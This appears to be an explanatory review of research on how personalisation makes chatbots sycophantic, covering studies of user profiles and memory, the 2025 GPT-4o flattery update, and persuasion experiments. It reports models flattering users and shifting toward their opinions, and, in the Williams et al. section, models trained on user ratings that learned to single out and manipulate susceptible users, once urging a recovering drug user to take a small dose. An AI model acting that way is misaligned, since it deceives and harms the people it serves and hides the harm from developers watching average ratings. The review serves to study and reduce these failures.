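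In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) distinguish a chatbot's manner from the substance of its answers. They gave nine models invented user profiles and had another model compare each personalised answer with a generic one. The score is the share of comparisons in which the personalised answer showed more of a given quality, so 50% means no difference.

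| Situation | More emotional validation | More hedging | More acceptance of the user's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging who was at fault | 64% | 68% | 51% |
| Giving personal advice | 66% | 70% | 27% |
| Debating as a peer | Not measured | Not measured | 70% |

When given a user's profile, the models became warmer and less direct in both personal advice and debate. They also challenged the user's view of the problem more often when giving advice, but became more open to the user's opinion in a debate. Kelley and Riedl argue that a model uses personal details to play its role more fully, so an adviser diagnoses the problem and a peer accommodates the user. This is plausible, but the two tests also used different questions and definitions of acceptance. In the advice test, acceptance meant accepting the assumptions behind a question.

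Kelley and Riedl ran ten-round debates in which one copy of Qwen3 235B defended a position and another repeatedly challenged it. Having the challenger's profile alone did not make the defender change sides significantly more often. The defender gave way more often when the challenger built each argument around invented personal experiences. The same thing happened when a simulated user pressed for something that conflicted with their own long-term goal.

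*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with a profile, with stored conversations, and with both. The table gives the models' average scores for resistance to three problems, so a lower score is worse.

| What a high score means | No user information | Profile | Stored conversations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer leaves out irrelevant personal details | 100 | 51 | 95 | 54 |
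| The answer includes the options useful to this user | 81 | 43 | 55 | 40 |
| The answer does not drift towards the user's preferences | 87 | 31 | 67 | 25 |

Wang and colleagues report average declines of 45.9%, 41.7% and 61.7%. These figures are the differences, in points, between the first and last columns, so they do not mean that 61.7% of answers became sycophantic. The 100 in the first row is expected, because a model that knows nothing about the user cannot mention irrelevant details about them.

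The second row is the most direct evidence that personalised answers can be narrow. The researchers collected about 20 possible answers to each request for advice, and a language model identified those useful to a particular user. Chatbots given a profile and stored conversations mentioned fewer than half of the useful options. Their omissions also varied with the user's gender, age and health, in line with social stereotypes. Omitting useful options isn't always a fault, though, because someone who asks for a restaurant may prefer three good suggestions to a list of twelve.

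The sycophancy score has a similar weakness. It measures how far an answer moves from a general one towards the user's preferences, which is partly what personalisation is for. When Wang and colleagues reversed a preference in the profile, 94.8% of the answers switched to the opposite side. Switching sides would be fine on a question about holidays but alarming on one about whether a medicine works.

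### Why the results conflict

Jain and colleagues found that profiles made some models much less likely to suggest wrongdoing, while Kelley and Riedl found no change in how models assigned blame, although both used dilemmas from the same forum. Jain and colleagues told the models to use profiles drawn from students' own conversations. Kelley and Riedl gave no such instruction, and their profiles were randomly generated, so the details often had nothing to do with the dilemma. Jain and colleagues also limited answers to 75 words, which left little room for both sympathy and criticism.

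The studies' results also differ for unrelated text, which raised agreement in some of the models Jain and colleagues tested but had no effect in Kelley and Riedl's test, which covered only Qwen3 235B in a one-turn debate. Jain and colleagues used conversations averaging 34,000 tokens (roughly 25,000 words), and inputs that long may change a model's behaviour whatever they contain.

Results on factual questions vary too. Kelley and Riedl found no systematic increase in sycophancy on a test of factual knowledge. Wang and colleagues found that a profile reduced accuracy by up to 4.3 points on questions about general knowledge, common sense and mathematics, but they had reworded the questions to make personalisation more likely. *When Personalization Misleads* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that models can also give false answers that fit a user's history. The danger is probably greatest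 when stored information is closely related to the question, since it then suggests a particular wrong answer.

In *Personalization Methods Should Address Sycophancy Risks to Improve LLM Alignment*, Tolety, Mika and colleagues argue that personalising to maximise user satisfaction will almost inevitably make models sycophantic. GPT-5.1's stable results and the more challenging advice in Kelley and Riedl's test show that personal information alone does not always make a model sycophantic. Tolety and colleagues' argument is stronger when developers also train a model on its users' approval.

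### Approval as a training signal

An update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, shows what can happen when developers give user ratings too much weight. The update, which OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025, flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began withdrawing the update the next day.

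OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the GPT-4o update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The weights given to different rewards can make a flattering answer beat an honest one, even if nobody intended to reward flattery. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval counts for 10% of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.77 to 0.63. At 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68.

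User ratings failed both as a training signal and as a test. Before the release, a small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the positive results, a decision it later called wrong.

The update used many people's ratings to train one model for everyone, so personalisation was not the main cause of the flattery. OpenAI saw cases where stored memories made the flattery worse, but had no evidence that they did so in general. Even a shared score can reward flattery if most raters enjoy it. A personal reward model could reduce flattery for users who dislike it, but would increase it for those who enjoy it most.

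Flattery can also change how people judge themselves. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that people who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and trusted it more. Training a system on such ratings will therefore reward the answers that cause these harms.

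### Steering susceptible users

If a model can tell its users apart, it may learn to manipulate only those who reward manipulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on ratings from simulated users, in settings such as therapy and booking assistance. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible to manipulation, a model learned to identify and target them while treating the others appropriately. In one simulated therapy session, it encouraged a recovering drug user to take a small dose.

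Suppose every user rates an honest answer 0.7. A manipulative answer gets 0.9 from the 2% of users who are susceptible and 0.2 from everyone else. Manipulating everyone averages 0.21, so a model that cannot tell users apart gets higher ratings by being honest. A model that manipulates only the 2% averages 0.704, slightly above the 0.7 for honesty. Training can favour even this small gain, but a developer who looks at average ratings would hardly notice it. A check of 100 random conversations would include about two with susceptible users.

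Williams and colleagues tried adding safety data to the training and using another model to filter out harmful conversations. These measures helped in some settings but backfired in others, leading to subtler manipulation. The experiment shows that such training can produce targeting, but not how often this happens in real products, because all the users were simulated.

Later work suggests that models may adjust to susceptible users even without further training on their ratings. In Kelley and Riedl's debates, models were more open to the opinions of users whose profiles suggested they liked validation, with the odds of a more open answer about 1.8 times as high. The profiles did not have to state this preference, because the models could infer it from other traits.

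### Whether tailoring makes persuasion stronger

Someone could also use people's personal information to try to change their minds. The evidence that this works better than a good general argument is mixed, and the larger experiments found little benefit.

The best-known positive result comes from *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025), in which 900 people debated online with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic details about the person they were debating, such as age, education and political affiliation. With those details, GPT-4 raised the odds that people would move towards its position by 81% compared with a human opponent. Without them, its advantage over human opponents was not statistically significant. Tailoring may not account for the whole 81%, because GPT-4 could have had a real advantage without the details that was too small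 to detect in a sample of this size.

In *Evaluating the Persuasive Influence of Political Microtargeting with Large Language Models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had 8,587 participants read political messages written by GPT-4, some of them tailored to the reader. The tailored messages changed opinions by 4.8 points and the general ones by 6.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

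A much larger experiment, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), covered 19 models, 707 political issues and nearly 77,000 people in Britain. It found that personalisation added less than one percentage point to a model's effect on opinions. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by as much as 51%, and better instructions raised it by up to 27%. The most persuasive methods worked largely by filling conversations with factual claims, and they also made those claims less accurate.

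In a single conversation about politics, the quantity of argument seems to matter much more than tailoring. This may not hold for an assistant that has stored months of private conversations, and these experiments did not test one. Such an assistant would have information about a person's fears, debts and arguments with relatives, as well as their age and party. It could also time its appeals for when the person was upset.

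### Diversity in ranking

A feed can counter the loop by including some items that it would not have selected from the user's past behaviour. In the example at the start of this section, random videos limited the narrowing with few drawbacks. Real feeds contain millions of items, many of them poor, so operators usually choose the extra items by a criterion such as agreement across viewpoints or the reliability of a news source.

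Two of the five rankings in Stray and colleagues' experiment reduced polarisation significantly on their own. One added news from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum, matched to the user's interests. The other promoted posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning and demoted insults and outrage. Overall, the five rankings reduced daily use by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 on X. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences with the rankings, so users might resist them somewhat even if engagement held up.

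Alternative rankings may also help people form more accurate beliefs. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users* describes a controlled online experiment with US residents by Jason Burton and colleagues. Personalised ranking by engagement left participants with less accurate and more polarised beliefs than the alternatives did. The experiment used its own selection of posts, so the effect on a commercial platform could be smaller.

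For chatbots, diversity means keeping useful options that do not fit the profile. A model could list the options before it reads the profile, then use the profile only to rank them. This would avoid the omissions that Wang and colleagues measured and still show each user the most suitable option first.

### Control over memory

Companies can let users see, edit and delete what a chatbot remembers, or turn its memory off for one conversation. Jain and colleagues suggest showing users their profile and which parts of it influenced an answer. They also suggest letting users adjust how much a chatbot personalises in long conversations, according to MIT News' *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*.

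The evidence for these controls is mostly indirect. Removing the profile lowered sycophancy in several models, so a user who turned it off would probably get more critical advice. But neither study tested whether people would turn it off. Someone who enjoys agreement has little reason to change the setting, even if they would prefer honest criticism on reflection. Deleting a memory also cannot undo the effects it has already had, such as convincing a user that a quarrel was entirely somebody else's fault.

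A model can also filter its own memories. Wang and colleagues prompted five models to check whether the stored information was necessary before answering. The average score for leaving out irrelevant details rose from 53 to 91, but the score for including useful options rose only from 35 to 43, and resistance to sycophancy from 12 to 40. It is apparently easier to stop a model mentioning a user's job in a maths answer than to stop it leaning towards the user's opinions.

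### Scoring facts separately from taste

A more reliable safeguard is to keep accuracy out of the personal score. In the GPT-4o example, the flattering answer won because enough approval could make up for lower quality. A developer could instead set a minimum quality score of 0.7 for all users and use personal preferences only to choose among the answers that meet it. The flattering answer, at 0.6, would be rejected however much the user liked it.

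In *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation*, Okite, Deng and colleagues count a model as robust only if its answers are both accurate and suited to the user. They tested 14 models. When given user preferences, even the strongest models got wrong about 5% of the questions they had answered correctly without them, and small models could get more than 20% wrong. A two-stage method, which separates answering the question from adapting the answer, improved robustness by an average of 25%. Sun and colleagues instead adjusted the model's internal processing as it answered, which also reduced factual errors without losing the personalisation.

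These methods need an agreed answer to check against, and many requests for advice do not have one. For example, reasonable people may disagree about whether a user was wrong to miss a friend's wedding. Jain and colleagues propose comparing the personalised answer with one written without knowledge of the user. If the general answer criticises the user and the personalised one does not, the chatbot could show both, or explain which personal detail changed the answer. A parent's illness could justify the change, but a preference for reassurance could not.
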